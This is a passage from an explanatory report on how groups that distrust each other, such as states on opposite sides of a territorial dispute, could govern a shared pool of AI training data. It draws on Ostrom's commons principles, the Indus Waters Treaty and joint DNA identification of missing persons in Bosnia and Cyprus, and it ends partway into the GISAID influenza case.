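# Governing pooled training data when the contributors distrust each other

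## What is pooled training data, and what do contributors fear?

Pooled training data are text, records or other material from several groups, used as one collection to train an AI model. The collection may be stored in one place or stay on its owners' separate computers. A contributor is a group, institution or state that supplies data to the pool and sets terms for their use. The custodian holds the pool, or runs the system through which people use it. A data user has permission to analyse the pool or to train models on it. Much of the difficulty in governing a pool arises because one party can hold more than one of these roles.

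Such pools already exist. The GovLab's *The Data Commons Landscape* (2025) lists 60 "data commons" that support AI development, about a third of them concerned with culture, language and the preservation of knowledge. The GovLab sorted them by region, field and data type, so the list doesn't show how many have members who distrust each other. A commons is a resource that a defined community shares under rules it helps to make, and there is a large body of theory on why some commons last. Putting data online for everyone does not make it a commons. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts Common Voice, a collection of donated speech recordings, with LAION-5B, an open set of images and captions from the web that had no means of settling disputes over consent and harmful content.

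Most writing on data commons addresses threats from outside. For instance, Open Future's *Commons-based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024) sets out six principles meant to keep commercial interests from capturing shared data sets. But contributors who distrust each other may also fear a fellow member.

### How a model learns from a pool

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and compares the prediction with the actual text. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The first stage of training, pretraining, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

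A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but most documents leave only a faint trace, spread over many weights and mixed with the traces of other documents. A developer therefore has to decide before training which sources to include, and *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes that there is little anyone can do afterwards to remove a particular source's effect.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to answer questions in a particular manner. One common method uses human preference judgements, in which people rate the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they preferred. Contributors can supply these judgements as well as documents. The model gets its vocabulary, facts and accounts of past events from the documents, while the judgements affect which of its possible answers it tends to give. A contributor that supplies half the documents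 and none of the judgements may therefore have less influence over the model's answer about a border than its share of the documents suggests.

### What combining data adds

Models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and a small community rarely has enough text of its own. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how far other people's languages can make up the difference. They ran 774 training experiments and fitted a formula for the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text in a given language:

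L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of text in each language. L∞ is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experimental results. φ and ψ are the exponents on K. φ was 0.11, so adding languages somewhat raises the error of a model of a given size. ψ was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present. To serve four times as many languages with no loss of quality, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 per cent less per language.

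Training text in one language most helps a model with other languages that share its script and family, and the benefit tends to run both ways. Longpre and colleagues single out Russian and Ukrainian as one of the highly symmetric pairs. Opponents in a territorial dispute are usually neighbours, and neighbours often write related languages, so the text that would help a community most may well belong to its adversary.

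A community that cannot get its neighbour's text may be able to use English instead. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on a group of mainly Slavic languages, with either English or Russian as the main supporting language. The two worked about equally well when they made up no more than half of the training text. Russian worked slightly better from 60 per cent, when the smaller languages had little text left, and a mixture of both gave the best results. The community therefore loses something by relying on English, but perhaps not very much.

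A second reason to combine data is to cover more populations, where the gap is wider. Polygenic indexes add up many small genetic effects to predict a person's traits. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* reports that people of non-European ancestry make up under 14 per cent of participants in the studies behind these scores. It also cites earlier work in which scores built on European samples lost about 37 per cent of their accuracy for people of South Asian ancestry, 50 per cent for East Asian and 78 per cent for African.

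No single data holder has enough rare cases to see a pattern. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports that standard genetic tests leave over half of patients with these diseases without a diagnosis. Solve-RD, the project it describes, pooled data from thousands of families across Europe, and a fresh analysis of 6,004 of those families helped to diagnose more than 500 patients.

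Pooling data helps some contributors much more than others. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) used data from 43,926 heart operations at 23 American hospitals to train models that predict kidney injury after surgery. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a patient who developed the injury above one who did not. Models trained at single hospitals scored 0.770, and the pooled model scored 0.856. Five hospitals had too few cases to train their own models, but the pooled model scored above 0.80 at four of them. The largest hospitals gained very little. Pooling data from four hospitals was enough to produce about half of the total improvement.

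The size of the improvement is a poor guide to what distrustful contributors to a language model would gain, because these hospitals belonged to one research network, had no dispute with each other, and were building a model to predict kidney injury. The pattern of who gains probably carries over better, and it creates a bargaining problem. The party with the most data has the least reason to join, and once a few have joined, each newcomer has less to offer.

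### Three contributors and one model

Suppose three contributors, A, B and C, agree to build a language model for the region they share. A and C claim the same territory, and B has no part in the dispute. Their documents include newspapers, schoolbooks, court judgments and clinic records, and C's also include interviews with families who fled the disputed area.

| Contributor | Share of documents | Wants | Fears |
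|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | A model for its schools and public offices, and a say to match what it supplies | Carrying the others; B and C combining against it; a model that repeats C's claim to the territory |
| B | 30% | A working model that it could not afford alone | Having to take sides; a quarrel that wrecks the project after B has handed over its data |
| C | 20% | A model fluent in its language, for which it has too little text of its own | A's account of the dispute drowning out its own; A's officials tracing the families in the interviews |

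The percentages count documents supplied, which may not match the mixture the model trains on, since a developer can repeat C's texts or use only some of A's. Foroutan and colleagues tested a similar case by varying the share of English in the training text. When they kept the total amount of text fixed, performance in the other languages began to fall once English exceeded about 40 per cent. When they kept the amount of text in the other languages fixed and added English, performance in those languages hardly fell, even with English at 60 per cent. So A's larger contribution need not harm the model's fluency in C's language, provided that it does not reduce the amount of C's text used in training.

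C worries that the model won't be fluent in C's language, and also that it will give A's version of the dispute. The experiments measured how well a model predicts text in a language, and a model could do that perfectly in C's language while still giving A's version.

### Whom they distrust

The custodian can harm every contributor at once. If a company holds the pool and goes bankrupt, its creditors may sell the data to a buyer whom A, B and C would all have refused. If the servers are on A's territory, A's police can use a warrant to seize C's interviews. Favouritism is harder to spot. The custodian might approve A's researchers in a week and C's in six months, or set a quality filter that happens to discard C's older texts. A custodian that belongs to a government also follows that government's foreign policy. The US government's medical research agency, NIH (2025), has closed its controlled-access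 repositories to institutions in "countries of concern". The stated aim is national security, and the rule may be sensible for those repositories, but a pool with members on both sides of a conflict could not work under such a rule if one member's government decided which countries to exclude.

A and C first fear that the other will contribute slanted data. A could fill its half of the pool with state newspapers, all of them genuine documents, and the model would learn A's account of the border as the ordinary way to describe it. There is some evidence that models already pick up such differences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three current models to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, including both sides' claims to Crimea, in 112 languages. He scored the results from −100 to 100 by taking average agreement with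 the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The ratings favoured Ukraine in every language, but less strongly in Russian (−44.97) than in Ukrainian (−70.49). *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split over Taiwan's sovereignty, with 15 of 17 models giving inconsistent answers in Chinese and English.

Neither result proves that slanted text caused the difference, and Chupilkin did not trace any statement back to training data. He does cite work by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, that comes closer to showing this. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data sets, and further training on such material shifted a model's answers. That is reason enough for A and C each to want to know what the other contributes.

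The risk of being outvoted depends on how votes are allocated. If each party has one vote, B and C can overrule A, which supplied half the documents. If votes are proportional to documents supplied and a motion needs a majority, A can block any motion and needs only one ally to pass one. Free-riding worries A more than the others. C might hand over poor scans, withhold its best archives and still receive the finished model. Even honest members can look like free-riders to A, since the small hospitals in the study by Cao and colleagues gave everything they had and still got far more out than they put in.

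Data users are often outsiders, such as a university, a company or a ministry. They may misuse the data, for example by using records approved for a translation tool to screen asylum claims. They may also leak the data. Data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, have already turned up for sale. Or they may do hostile research, sometimes without breaking any rule. A historian with proper access to C's interviews could select from them to argue that the families left of their own accord. Communities also object to uses that harm no identifiable person. In a 2023 consultation described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons*, some participants worried that AI trained on openly licensed works would distort their meaning or override a community's norms about sacred knowledge.

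These fears overlap because A is also a data user. C may trust the custodian entirely and still object to a rule that gives every contributor access to the whole pool.

### Why a copy is hard to call back

Data are nonrival, which means that many firms can use the same medical records or driving data simultaneously (Jones and Tonetti 2020, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*). C can give its archive to the pool and still have all of it. Overuse, which can deplete shared pasture and water, is therefore hardly a problem for pooled data.

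Jones and Tonetti add that firms may hoard data anyway, for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. Copying leaves the data intact, but the holder no longer has exclusive access to it. For C's interviews, exclusive access is most of what matters, because the names of villages and the routes people took are harmless while only C has them but become dangerous if A gets a copy.

Pasture is also easier to recover than data. After a village expels a herder, the grass grows back, but a data user whom C expels may still have the files, and C has no dependable way of finding out. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall a trained model's weights once they have released them for anyone to download. Contributors therefore have most of their bargaining power before they hand anything over, and they need to settle the terms then.

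### The usual safeguards

Research institutions have long relied on three safeguards, usually in combination. The first is to de-identify the data, which means removing names and other direct identifiers from records about individuals. NIH's proposed policy of December 2025 accepts either of two standards from US health privacy law. The data holder can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, or an expert can determine that the data meet the legal test. De-identified records may still be traceable. An interview that mentions a village, a date and a burnt mill can identify a family to anyone from the area, and NIH recognises in its proposal that people with unusual attributes run a higher risk. De-identification also does little to protect a group as a whole, because clinic records without names can still show where C's people live and what they suffer from.

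Controlled access means that only approved users may use the data, for approved purposes and under a signed agreement. The NIH proposal would require repositories, at a minimum, to review each request in advance, check who is asking, restrict sharing with countries of concern and apply a recognised security standard. A website that only asks visitors to register does not qualify as controlled access.

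The signed document is a data use agreement. In the one NIH has used for human genomic data since January 2025, the researcher and their institution both accept the terms. They may use the data for one described project, for one year at a time. They must not try to identify anyone, sell the data or pass them to people outside the approved request. They must report a breach within 24 hours and destroy their copies when the project closes, except for an encrypted minimum they may keep to support published results. NIH can also refuse or stop a project that has significant potential to harm participants, their families or the populations they belong to, which partly addresses the fear of hostile research.

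Two features of this agreement would trouble A, B and C. First, the custodian holds the power, because NIH alone judges what counts as harm to a group, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Second, the investigators who supplied a data set are not limited to one described project, if they have ethics approval where it applies and meet the study's other terms. Among colleagues, this exemption is a courtesy to the people who did the work. But if A, B and C copied it for the whole pool, A could use C's interviews for purposes that C had never seen described.

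## What makes shared resources last when the users are divided?

The best-known argument that sharing ends in ruin comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1968 about a pasture that any herder may use. Suppose ten herders graze it, and one more cow is worth 1 unit to its owner but does 3 units of damage to the grass. The ten share the damage equally, so the owner gains 1, loses 0.3 and buys the cow, although the group is 2 units worse off. Every herder faces the same calculation, and together they add cows until the grass is gone. Hardin saw only two ways out, private ownership and state control. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that people debating AI still choose between the same two options, in which either companies own the data and models or regulators impose rules.

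The political scientist Elinor Ostrom answered Hardin in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Hardin's pasture had no rules about who could graze it or how much, but she found that few real pastures are like that. She studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, where it is hard to keep people out and, as Ostrom defines them in *Reformulating the Commons*, each person's use leaves less for the rest. Many communities had managed such resources for generations without selling them or handing them to the state. Their rules varied, but the systems that lasted tended to share eight general features, which Ostrom called design principles.

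Ostrom's principles do not require users to trust each other at the start. She thought people were fallible and willing to keep a rule as long as most others kept it too. Each principle makes it easier to see what others are doing, or less risky to rely on them, so trust can grow.

The table below restates the principles and suggests what each would require of the pool that A, B and C want to build. The last column gives the number of real cases that supported each principle for every case that went against it, taken from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010).

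| Principle | What it would require of the pool | Cases for, per case against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | A list of members and approved data users, and a decision on whether trained weights belong to the pool | Users 5.3; resource 2.2 |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Tighter rules for C's interviews than for A's newspapers, and a return for each contributor that reflects the data, money and work it puts in | Fit 5.0; proportion 10.0 |
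| Users can help to change the rules | A way for A, B and C to revise the terms of access, whatever voting rule they choose | 2.8 |
| Monitoring by people who answer to the users | Records of every search and training run, open to auditors whom all three contributors appoint | Monitors exist 3.8; monitors answer to users 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning for a late report, suspension for an unapproved use, expulsion for passing on the interviews | 2.3 |
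| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel that can hear C's complaint about a quality filter before the training run is over | 3.2 |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | A promise from each government not to seize the pool or override its rules | 2.2 |
| Nested layers of organisation | Each contributor governs its own archive, and a joint body governs only what they train together | 2.0 |

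### How well the principles have held up

Cox and colleagues collected 91 studies that appeared after Ostrom's book and scored each on its support for the book's principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, so a good deal of the criticism came from work that didn't examine any particular forest or fishery.

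They then took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and, where the study gave enough information, whether each principle was present. A case counted in favour of a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it.

The strongest result concerned monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users. They were present in 27 of 29 successful cases and in only one of nine failures. Two forests in Nepal, both with hired guards, suggest why. At Jylachitti, the households paid and supervised the guards. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid them, the villagers had no part in supervising them, and by the end of the study people were starting to cut too much timber. For a data pool, this is an argument against leaving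 all the auditing to the custodian, however competent its staff.

Nested layers had the weakest support. They were present in 27 of 31 successes but also in 13 of 20 failures, and the association was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The figures for resource boundaries, freedom from outside interference and graduated sanctions were only slightly better. That is awkward for a pool that crosses borders, because nested layers and freedom from interference are the two principles that deal with a group's relations with larger powers.

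These are correlations, and in some cases cause and effect may be reversed. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which the forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hire guards once a forest is already in poor condition. They did not examine large systems that extend beyond a community. They thought several principles, including proportional benefits and ways to settle conflicts, would plausibly apply to such systems, but had no data to show it.

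They also accepted the criticism that the eight principles are incomplete. One omission is how much the users need the resource, since people who can do without it have less reason to keep the rules. Singleton and Taylor, two critics they quote, thought Ostrom's successful communities lasted because their members were "mutually vulnerable". A, B and C are not equally vulnerable, because C has too little text to build a fluent model alone, while A could probably build a passable one.

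### When the users are divided

Cox and colleagues include differences within and between user groups among the factors that the principles leave out. In one of their cases, at Chilika Lake in eastern India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch in the 1990s. The two sides had no workable way to settle the dispute, and it led to the shooting of four community members in 1999.

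In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action* (2001), Varughese and Ostrom studied 18 groups of forest users in Nepal and found that differences among members did not strongly predict how much a group did together. They concluded that good institutions could overcome these differences, provided that the people who controlled the rules stood to gain from spending time and effort on improving them.

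That condition could be a problem for A, B and C. A supplies half the documents and might expect to write the rules, but the largest hospitals in the study by Cao and colleagues gained very little from pooling. If A also gains little, a founding agreement that lets A write the rules would rely on the contributor with the least reason to write them well.

Eighteen groups is a small sample, but later studies in the Himalayas found broadly similar results. Adhikari and Lovett (2006), in *Institutions and collective action*, measured economic and social inequality in forest user groups in Nepal and found no clear effect on cooperation. *Heterogeneity and Common Pool Resources* distinguishes between differences in wealth, social identity and interest in the forest across 54 forest communities in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Cooperation did not depend on loyalty to one's own caste, but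 very large differences in wealth could reduce it. The difference in size between A and C may therefore matter as much as their history.

None of this explains what goes wrong when a divided group fails. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) studied this in Kampala, Uganda, in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* A survey of 594 local informants confirmed that ethnically diverse areas organised less crime prevention. The researchers then had 300 randomly chosen people from a poor and very diverse neighbourhood play games for money. Each game tested a different explanation, and the results did not support most of them.

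Members of different groups did not want noticeably different things from local services. They also did not care more about their own group. In one game, a player split 1,000 shillings, about a day's income, with two strangers whose photographs they could see. When the strangers could not see who was giving, players gave each of them about 230 shillings on average, and gave no more to members of their own ethnic group. Working together was not clearly easier within a group either. Pairs from the same group solved a puzzle 48 per cent of the time and mixed pairs 38 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance.

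Two other results did show a difference. In one, 148 people looked for a stranger using a photograph, a name and a parish. Those looking for a member of their own group succeeded 43 per cent of the time, and the others 28 per cent, though the difference was only weakly significant. This suggests that someone who cheats a member of their own group is easier to track down.

The other difference appeared when the researchers repeated the money game and let the recipients see the giver. The most selfish players, about 40 per cent of the sample, had not favoured their own group when nobody could see them, but now gave its members between 23 and 52 shillings more. Habyarimana and colleagues conclude that people expect to answer for cheating their own group but not for cheating outsiders. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, in *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, adds that such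 habits may be easier to change than deep hostility.

If that is right, an agreement that lets A and C see each other's conduct and penalizes cheating could supply some of what they lack. But the researchers chose Kampala partly because it was peaceful enough for such work, and the players were individuals risking a day's income. The players also wanted different things from local services, but those differences did not follow ethnic lines. The explanation that groups want different things failed in Kampala, but it may well apply to A and C, because they disagree about what the model should say about the border, though both want it to be fluent.

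### Two hostile states and one river system

The Indus Waters Treaty is a closer match for A and C than a forest group is, because its parties are states that have fought wars with each other. *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) reports that India and Pakistan signed it in 1960 after nine years of negotiation, with the World Bank as a third signatory. The treaty gave Pakistan three western rivers and about 80 per cent of the basin's water. India got three eastern rivers and defined rights to irrigate, generate power and store water on the western ones.

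The Indus Waters Treaty mostly divided the rivers between India and Pakistan, so neither country needed the other's agreement on how to run its own. The treaty otherwise had much of what Ostrom would recommend. Each country appointed a commissioner, and the two commissioners met regularly and could inspect works on either side. Disputes they could not settle went to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration. Article VI required each country to send the other its daily readings of river flow and canal withdrawals every month. The arrangement survived the wars of 1965 and 1971.

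On 23 April 2025, a day after militants killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It did so to put pressure on Pakistan, which it accused of supporting terrorism, and not because Pakistan had broken the water rules. Naho Mirumachi, a water politics specialist cited by King's Global Affairs, points out that the text allows the parties to modify or terminate the treaty but does not mention abeyance. Mirumachi considers the treaty still legally in place.

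India's position on the Indus Waters Treaty had not changed by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). The news agency IANS reported in *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) that India says the treaty will stay in abeyance until Pakistan completely stops cross-border terrorism, and that India has dismissed a recent award by the Court of Arbitration as void. India's response shows that a court offers little protection if one party can refuse to recognize it.

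So far, though, India has diverted little additional water under the suspension. It cannot use much more of the western rivers without reservoirs, as Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains, and Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, expects large-scale storage or diversion to take years. Sharing data was much easier to stop. India stopped sending regular readings, and when floods threatened in August 2025, it warned Pakistan through its High Commission in Islamabad instead of through the commissioners.

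A data pool has no equivalent of the missing reservoirs, so A could stop supplying documents within a day of a border incident. If it already had a copy of C's interviews, it could start to misuse them just as quickly. Good rules about data would not prevent this, because the quarrel may have nothing to do with data. But the contributors can agree in advance what a suspension means, including who may still use the pool, whether training stops, and what happens to the copies each side holds. They could also follow the treaty and keep separate whatever they don't need to share.

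### What changes when the resource is data

Hardin's calculation doesn't apply to data, because a second user leaves the first user's copy intact. In *Common governance of data*, the economist Coyle (2020) therefore calls the data commons a metaphor. She still recommends starting from Ostrom's principles, because the useful information in one person's data depends on other people's data. A person's heart rate, for example, means little without an average to compare it with.

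Some of what the data depend on does run down with use or neglect, including the labour available to maintain them. Linåker and Runeson (2022), in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, examined three groups that openly share data, respectively on road images, alarms at a research facility and job advertisements. None of them needed to ration use, and their rules mostly encouraged people to use the data and help maintain them. In a pool for AI training, maintenance includes removing duplicates, documenting sources and keeping track of consent. If B does most of this work and the others do little or nothing, free-riding becomes a problem again.

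People's willingness to contribute can be depleted too. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, argue that each time data reach someone who should not have them, people become warier of sharing with anyone, including those who would use the data well. The same could happen between contributors. If one of A's researchers leaked even an interview, C might withdraw from the whole project, and B, which had done nothing wrong, would lose the model. Misuse resembles overgrazing in that the person who gains from it bears only part of the harm.

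These differences also change what the principles can achieve. A boundary around data is useful mainly before release, when it takes locks, contracts and staff to keep people out, whereas a boundary around a pasture stays useful because herders have to come back for more grass. Since expelled users may keep their files, expulsion hurts them only if they still want something from the pool, such as new documents, corrections or the next version of the model. Contributors who plan to rely on expulsion would do well to keep something valuable in reserve.

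Breaches of a data pool's rules are also hard to see, because copying a file is a private act that leaves the original unchanged. In some irrigation systems in Peru, by contrast, farmers water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see anyone who takes water out of turn. Cox and colleagues note that monitoring there takes almost no extra effort because it is a by-product of the work. Coyle adds that Ostrom's groups were small enough to watch one another and apply social pressure, while data may pass among thousands of users in many countries.

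This is a problem for a data pool, because monitors who answer to the users had the best record of anything Cox and colleagues tested. A pool has to build the visibility that the Peruvian farmers already had. One way is a secure research environment, a computer system in which approved users work on data they are not allowed to take out. The system can record what each user does, and auditors appointed by A, B and C can read the records. But the custodian who runs the system also needs to be monitored.

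### Commons frameworks for AI data

Several organisations have tried to turn commons theory into advice for people who run data pools. Mozilla and the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University jointly produced *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021), which goes through the eight principles one by one and adds questions for organisers to answer. The framework covers money, volunteers' time and conduct in online forums as well as the data. It defines the boundary of a commons by a purpose and a set of values. It also says sanctions should take account of intent and harm, so that a member would not lose its place over an honest mistake.

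Ostrom wanted governments to leave users' institutions alone, but Ruhaak and colleagues substantially change this principle, asking instead how far the commons complies with outside rules such as data protection law. Compliance is sensible advice within a single country, but A and C have different governments, and an order from A's police to hand over the interviews could be lawful in A. Ruhaak and colleagues' version of nested layers fits the three contributors better, because it lets a large commons split into smaller ones that exchange data on agreed terms.

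Linåker and Runeson object that the framework does not explain how its guidance was derived, and they treat it as practical advice without a theoretical foundation. It is probably most useful as a checklist of questions for anyone drafting an agreement for A, B and C. The drafter would still have to find out which answers work among opponents.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* keeps Ostrom's principles and applies them to more than data. It divides AI into five layers: data, computing power, models, shared knowledge (such as tests and software), and energy. It then examines how well an institution meets each principle in each layer. A consortium of hospitals that trains models jointly, for instance, might have clear boundaries and good monitoring but weak graduated sanctions. This method classifies institutions but does not test whether the principles make AI projects last. Its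 most useful warning for a pool is that good governance of one layer is fragile on its own. A, B and C could run their archive very well and still depend on whoever owns the computers that train the model.

In their primer for Open Future, Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski chose not to start from Ostrom because they thought policymakers and practitioners needed to move from universal principles to guidance based on the characteristics of data. They use "commons" more broadly than Ostrom did, to mean any approach that challenges individual property as the main way of organising control. Their design has nine elements under three headings. Access covers sharing rules, a permission system and technology to protect privacy. Collective governance requires a defined community, a trusted institution and democratic control. Public value comes from a social mission, licences that return benefits to the community,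 and teaching people to use data.

The primer improves on Ostrom's list by dealing more directly with privacy and permissions. It is less specific than its reasons for setting Ostrom aside might suggest, because it proposes one set of principles for all data commons and leaves the differences between kinds of data to later work. It mentions sanctions only in passing and does not treat dispute resolution separately. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski are mainly concerned with large companies that take control of data from the public, and they look to governments for funding and legal support. But A and C have no institution they both trust, and each would have good reason to suspect one funded by the other's government.

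## Have political opponents pooled sensitive data before?

Political opponents have pooled sensitive data before, though not often. Of the four well-documented cases, two concern people who disappeared during conflicts in Bosnia and Cyprus, one concerns the genetic sequences of viruses, and one concerns the genomes of Africans. These cases are a biased sample because all four produced institutions that lasted long enough to be studied, while groups that negotiated and gave up have left few records. The cases therefore show that pooling is possible, but not how often it succeeds. None of these pools was created to train a general-purpose AI model.

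### Bosnia: DNA from every side of a war

The 1992–95 war in Bosnia and Herzegovina divided Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), Serbs and Croats. About 31,000 people were still missing when the war ended, according to ICMP's *Stocktaking Report* (2026). Many lay in graves on land that another side controlled. Families had reason to fear that officials from another side would look for their own community's dead first, or would hide evidence of crimes.

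The pool combined blood samples from relatives with bone samples that local authorities took from exhumed bodies. An outside body held it, the International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP), which US President Bill Clinton had proposed in 1996. A child inherits one version of each genetic marker from each parent, so ICMP's software searched for a relative and a bone that shared a version at every marker. Unrelated people sometimes match this way by chance, so staff tested more markers or another relative before reporting a match based on one donor.

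A small collection from one community would have been much less useful, because nobody knew in advance who the remains belonged to. *Coordinating the Identification Efforts of the Missing From the Former Yugoslavia* (Rizvic and Huffine, 2004) reports that investigators identified only 73 victims from Srebrenica between 1996 and 1999, although they had more than 4,500 body bags of remains. In November 2001, ICMP identified a 15-year-old boy from Srebrenica with no prior idea who he was. It made over 600 more such matches by August 2002.

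Rizvic and Huffine, who worked for ICMP, say it barcoded the blood samples to avoid charges of favouritism and win the support of family organisations from different ethnic groups. Bones were also barcoded before they went to the laboratory, so the analysts could not tell where a bone came from or the person's likely ethnicity. Barcoding dealt very well with the fear of favouritism in the laboratory, but it could not address concerns about where the authorities chose to dig.

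The relatives' profiles were to be used only for identification. Most relatives had signed a form that promised this, according to prosecutors at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). When the tribunal tried Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, he asked for ICMP's whole database of profiles so that his own expert could check the identifications. ICMP refused to release any without the families' consent. ICTY's *Decision on the Accused's Motion for Binding Order* (2013) describes a compromise in which Karadžić would receive the data for 300 cases if the relatives, about 1,200 people in all, agreed. ICMP obtained consent for 286 cases. Karadžić asked the judges to order the release of the other 14, and they refused.

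The families won, but on narrow grounds. The judges thought 286 cases were enough to test ICMP's work, and pointed out that Karadžić could replace the 14 with others. They did not decide whether consent takes priority over a court order, or even whether they could issue a binding order to a body like ICMP. If the 14 cases had been essential to a fair trial, the families might have lost. In its later data policy, ICMP (2016) says it may accept a court order in place of consent if the order serves a substantial public interest and is proportionate. C should expect that a court order could also override any promise that its interviews will only ever train a model.

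By June 2025 Bosnia had accounted for about 23,500 of the missing. ICMP had matched 15,716 people by DNA, using 74,415 samples from relatives. It also reports almost equal success rates in the country's two halves, with 75 per cent in the Federation, where most people are Bosniaks or Croats, and 76 per cent in the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. That is encouraging, but the rates are by place rather than ethnic group, and the victims at Srebrenica, which is in Republika Srpska, were Bosniaks. ICMP's regional figures also vary widely, from 91 per cent for Srebrenica to 59 per cent for Upper Podrinje, also in the east.

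Some mistakes predate the pool. By 2001, officials had identified about 8,000 people without using DNA, and an ICMP director told the BBC that error rates with such methods can reach 15 to 20 per cent (*Blood tests help Bosnian families find closure after war*).

Distrust also persisted, much of it directed at the Missing Persons Institute, a Bosnian state body. IWPR's *War of Words Over Missing Bosnian Serbs* (2011) reported that Serb associations accused the institute of neglecting missing Serbs. The institute replied that it had identified more Bosniaks because more Bosniaks had died. Having a Serb, a Croat and a Bosniak on its board did not end the dispute. SRNA's *Missing Persons Institute anti-Serb, low trust in new Board* describes complaints from Serb families that extend to the Serbs on the board. SRNA is Republika Srpska's news agency and has a side in the dispute, but the complaint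 is plausible. A community may not regard the person who holds its seat as its representative.

### Cyprus: a mandate without blame

Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots disappeared during fighting between the two communities in 1963–64 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Each community suspected the other of hiding what it knew about where the bodies were. In 1981 their leaders agreed to set up the Committee on Missing Persons. It has one member from each community and a third whom the International Committee of the Red Cross selects and the UN Secretary-General appoints. The committee decides by consensus, so either community can block a decision.

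The two sides pooled information about burial sites, the remains they recovered and relatives' DNA, but they partly divided custody. Financial Mirror's *Missing persons committee proposals finalised* reports that a Turkish Cypriot laboratory collected blood from Turkish Cypriot relatives, while the committee prepared a joint laboratory to examine the bones. Families could therefore give blood within their own community and still have it used in a joint search.

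The committee is not allowed to say who was responsible for a death or what caused it. This rule allowed cooperation between governments that would never have agreed on a history of the conflict. It also let people who knew of a grave help without the committee making a finding against them. But the rule has been hard on some families. *The missing truth in Cyprus* describes relatives who receive a box of bones and a confirmed identity but no account of what happened. When the committee surveyed relatives in 2019, they said they needed to know what had happened.

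The exclusion also doesn't bind anyone outside the committee. A United Nations working group notes that the Republic of Cyprus has a police unit to investigate the circumstances of these deaths once the remains are identified. An identification made for humanitarian reasons can therefore lead to a criminal inquiry. A rule against studying the border dispute within a data pool would have the same gap if A's ministries could take the pool's results and study the dispute elsewhere.

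By September 2024 the committee had identified 1,051 of the 2,002 people on its list (Cyprus Mail, *Pierre Gentile begins as CMP's new third member*, 2024). They were 756 Greek Cypriots, about 50 per cent of that community's missing, and 295 Turkish Cypriots, about 60 per cent of theirs, so the smaller community has done at least as well as the larger one. The total has since reached 1,100 (Politis, *CMP Has Identified 1,100 Missing Persons, House Committee Told*). The committee has begun to use AI to help find remains (Hürriyet Daily News, *Cypriot committee turns to AI to find missing persons*).

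For years, however, the committee achieved almost nothing. CyprusNet's *Cyprus Missing Persons*, written after the third member died in January 2000 and before anyone filled the seat, states that the committee had not solved any cases. It attributes this to the narrow mandate and to people who withheld what they knew. Exhumations under the committee's programme began only in 2006.

Access to land is still a problem. ICMP's account of the committee notes that the founding agreement requires access throughout the island. In March 2026 the Council of Europe's committee of ministers was still calling on Turkey to open every area where remains might lie and to share what it knew (Cyprus Mail's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to grant access to burial sites* (2026)). Consensus kept both communities involved, but it gave neither a way to make the Turkish army open its land.

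### GISAID: virus data in exchange for credit

In the influenza dispute, Indonesia distrusted drug companies and the international system that supplied them. Countries had long sent virus samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), from which companies could get them free. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 avian influenza, and the standoff continued through 2007. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia had provided. Indonesia complained that poor countries supplied the material for vaccines they could not afford.

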